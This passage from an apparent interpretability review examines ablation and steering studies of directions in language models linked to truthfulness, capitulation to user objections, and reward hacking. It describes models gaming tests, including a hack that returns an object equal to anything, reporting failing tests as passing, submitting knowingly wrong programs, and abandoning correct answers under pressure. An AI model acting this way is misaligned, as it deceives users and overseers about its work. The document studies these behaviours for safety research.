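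Compensation could still explain part of the weak effect, and the way Tiwari and colleagues sorted the features makes this more likely. They ranked each feature's importance to the output by the slope of the true-or-false margin. As in attribution patching, a feature ranks low if later layers cancel most of its direct effect. Low-ranked features that align with the probe go into the probe-only group, so that group will tend to contain features whose effects are cancelled this way.

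Such cancellation is plausible because Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights when Gemma-2-9B judged true and false statements, and Tiwari and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of that model. Researchers could test for this by removing the probe-only features while holding suspected counterweights at their original outputs. If many more answers changed than when the features alone were removed, later layers must take those features as input. It would then be wrong to describe the features as readable and unused, even though their net effect on the answers is small.

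Counting changed answers could also miss an effect on the margin. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model kept answering "True" or "False" and repeated the comparison on statements they had not used to rank the features. These checks make general damage and overfitting unlikely explanations for the larger effect of the shared features, but neither addresses compensation.

Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" but only 4 from "False" to "True". Setting these features to zero apparently acted as evidence that a statement was false. The model had been told to answer incorrectly, and the removal lowered its share of factually correct answers from 40 to 33 percent. This drop would be expected if the truth signal restrained lying, but a general shift toward "False" could also cause it. Replacing each feature with the midpoint of its values on matched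 true and false statements would help distinguish these explanations.

The share of changed answers rose to 31 percent when Tiwari and colleagues removed the top 96 shared features, then fell to 10 percent when they removed all 126. They attribute the drop to the lowest-ranked features, which pushed the answer the other way, so removing both groups cancelled much of the effect. The drop resembles self-repair, but this explanation involves no response from a later component.

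### Giving in to a user's objections

A model can also switch from a right answer to a wrong one because a user objects, which Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) call capitulation. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, they asked eight models trivia questions, objected to their answers, and recorded how often the models capitulated. To find a direction for capitulation, they subtracted the average activity before the model kept its answer from the average before it switched, comparing only responses to the same question.

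This direction predicted switching with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.78, depending on the model. They had decided in advance to treat 0.70 as the minimum for a usable direction, and three models exceeded it. They then ablated the direction in two of those three and in one model that had fallen short, using questions they had not used to find it:

| Model | AUROC | Switched before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
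|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

In every layer, they removed the direction before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. The second removal keeps the MLP from using anything that attention in the same layer writes along the direction. Backup components and copies of the information along other directions could still hide part of the effect.

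Removing the direction made the larger Qwen model switch less often, which supports the view that the direction drives capitulation, but about three quarters of the switches remained. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the direction is involved in capitulation but do not claim it is the whole mechanism.

Their negative control can't show that the ablation worked in the larger Qwen model but not in the smallest model. They ablated the direction in the smallest model because it had failed the 0.70 test, and they interpret the outcome as no effect. But the confidence interval includes a fall of 4.8 points, the same as the effect in the larger model. Removing random directions from the larger model would have tested more directly whether the effect was specific to this direction.

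The null result for Llama is more informative, because its interval excludes a fall of 4.8 points. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that a direction's accuracy predicts whether the model uses it, and that Llama's was barely good enough. The same pattern would appear if the ablation had failed to remove the signal. If an inaccurate direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the one the model uses, ablating it leaves $1 - 0.5^2 = 75$ percent of the signal. Aamir and Bin Adil did not train a new probe after the ablation, so they can't tell how much information remained.

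The measurement was also noisy. The language model that graded the replies agreed with a human on 81 percent of a sample, and about 13 percent of Llama's replies degenerated into repetition, with or without the ablation. It's also unclear what the direction encodes, because each question received each kind of objection only once. Every comparison between switching and holding firm therefore also compared two kinds of objection, such as an appeal to an expert and an expression of disappointment. A later check suggested that the direction didn't mainly encode the kind of objection, but didn't rule out some influence.

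### A signal of failure that promotes cheating

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure is supposed to check. For example, a model asked to write a working program might edit the tests instead. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) count a program as a hack when it passes at least 80% of an incomplete set of tests ($R \ge 0.8$) but less than 10% of a complete set ($R^* < 0.1$). One such hack returns an object designed to count as equal to anything, so the program passes every comparison without computing an answer.

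Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Bad* that a signal of failing work encourages cheating, although one might expect it to restrain it, as an error signal might prompt a correction. To find this signal, they used 1,774 short stories, written by models, about everyday tasks going well or badly, such as tuning an old piano. None of the stories mentions reward hacking. They subtracted the average activity for tasks going well from the average for tasks going badly, and called the resulting direction "task badness".

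They then gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so the model could pass only by cheating. In the ten turns before it cheated, activity along the direction rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the length of the residual stream vector. In runs where it didn't cheat, the corresponding rise was 0.2 percentage points.

To find out whether the signal affected cheating, they steered the model by adding or subtracting a fixed multiple of the direction while it worked. On one task, the model cheated in 97 percent of unsteered runs. Subtracting an amount equal to 12.5 percent of the vector's length reduced this to 83 percent, and larger amounts reduced it further:

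| Amount subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies noting the contradiction, in runs without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39% | 99% |
| 37.5% | 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |

Cheating disappeared completely, but at the strongest dose the model repeatedly reported failing tests as passing in 13 of 20 runs. If it was processing those failures as successes, little would have prompted it to cheat, which makes the result less encouraging.

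The 25 percent dose is better evidence, because the model still identified the contradiction and its scores on general ability tests hardly changed, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left cheating at its usual rate. Subtracting a direction for nostalgia reduced it only to 83 percent, and subtracting one for desperation, which earlier research had linked to reward hacking, reduced it to 64 percent.

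On a second task, they added the direction instead. The model cheated in 41 percent of unsteered runs, 75 percent of runs at the 12.5 percent dose, and 87 percent at the 25 percent dose. A researcher who assumed that signs of failure restrain cheating, and tested only whether suppressing them increased cheating, would have missed this effect.

Other models responded less consistently. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction lowered the cheating rate from 18.7 to 4.0 percent, but adding it did not raise the rate. In Gemma-4-31B, on tasks with contradictory tests, adding the direction increased cheating and subtracting it reduced cheating. Steering had no effect on a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work, perhaps because the instructions did not make clear whether copying was forbidden.

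### Ablating the directions behind reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues tested ablation as well as steering. They trained language models on programming problems using tests with deliberate loopholes, and most of their detailed experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. They found three directions, which track whether the model judges a solution to be correct, whether it expects the tests to accept the solution, and whether it can identify a loophole. For each direction $v$, they chose one layer and computed

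$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v .$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely. A smaller value leaves some of it, and a value above 1 reverses its sign. The researchers chose $\alpha$ on separate problems before the final test. Ablating all three directions together reduced reward hacking and largely preserved the model's accuracy on ordinary programming problems, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the reduction.

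Any compensation was therefore incomplete. The ablation targeted each direction at only one layer, so later layers could have restored part of the signal. If they did, the directions contributed more than the reduction suggests. The ablation may instead have exaggerated their contribution if the chosen $\alpha$ was above 1.

The combined result also does not show what each direction does on its own. Recognising that a solution is wrong might restrain cheating while recognising a loophole promotes it, in which case removing both would show only the difference between the two effects. Examples from Beigi and colleagues suggest that recognising a wrong solution may not restrain cheating much by the end of training. Late in one run, the model wrote that its program did not solve the problem, but that it would submit the program because the tests would accept it.

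None of these five studies measured self-repair. The researchers recorded what models answered, how often the models cheated, or what a probe could decode, but not how later heads and MLPs changed their contributions after an intervention. The true/false verdict experiment by Ahmad and colleagues remains the closest measurement for a truth signal. If self-repair occurred in the ablations that changed behaviour, the reported effects understate what the signal contributed. Self-repair could also explain Jayabahu's null result and the one in Llama, but so could incomplete removal of the signal.

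### Steering compared with ablation

Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. In the earlier toy network with hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, for example, the second value is always zero in ordinary runs, so setting it to zero changes nothing, but adding 1 to it raises the output by 2.

The size of the intervention matters for the same reason. Just before Qwen cheated, activity along the "task badness" direction was about 6 percent of the vector's length, so ablating the direction would have subtracted about 6 percent. The dose that cut cheating to 39 percent subtracted 25 percent, which took the activity well past zero, to about −19 percent. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues note that their effective doses were about ten times the natural rise before a hack, and that natural changes in the signal probably explain only part of the cheating.

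Steering can also change an answer without changing the property the direction is named after. When Jayabahu pushed strongly along either truth direction at layer 24, the instructed Gemma model told every rival that the bit was 1, so its answer was true only when the bit was 1. Pushing the other way made it always answer 0. A researcher who tested only rounds where the bit was 1 would have wrongly concluded that steering had made the model honest.

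A direction's accuracy as a probe also poorly predicted how much steering along it changed the model's answers. At layer 32, in rounds where the bit was 1, steering along the direction from mixed rounds produced truthful answer rates from 37 to 52 percent. The direction from ally rounds, which is worse at identifying the truth when the model lies, produced rates from 16 to 93 percent.

Compensation can affect steering too, so a weak response to steering doesn't show that a signal is unimportant. A counterweight opposes any increase in the signal. A dormant backup doesn't oppose increases, but it could replace some of the signal when researchers subtract it. In a long answer, the model may also detect an error in its text and start again, as Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did when McKenzie and colleagues steered it off topic.

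Normalisation causes a further problem at large doses. Adding a vector perpendicular to the residual stream, with $\alpha$ times its length, makes the total longer by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$. Normalisation then shrinks everything else by that factor. The reduction is about 3 percent at a dose of $\alpha = 0.25$ and 11 percent at 0.5, but 41 percent at 1.37, the largest dose in some of Jayabahu's experiments. Steering with random vectors of the same length helps show how much of an effect comes from this shrinkage.

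Researchers could test more directly whether the model normally relies on the "task badness" signal by holding the signal at the level seen on solvable tasks. After Qwen cheated, the signal fell close to that level, to 0.8 percent of the vector's length. Keeping it there throughout a run would require a change of about 5 percent just before the usual point of cheating, instead of 25 percent at every token. If the model then cheated less often, the natural rise in the signal must normally contribute to cheating. If it cheated just as often, researchers would still need to check for copies of the signal and for compensation.
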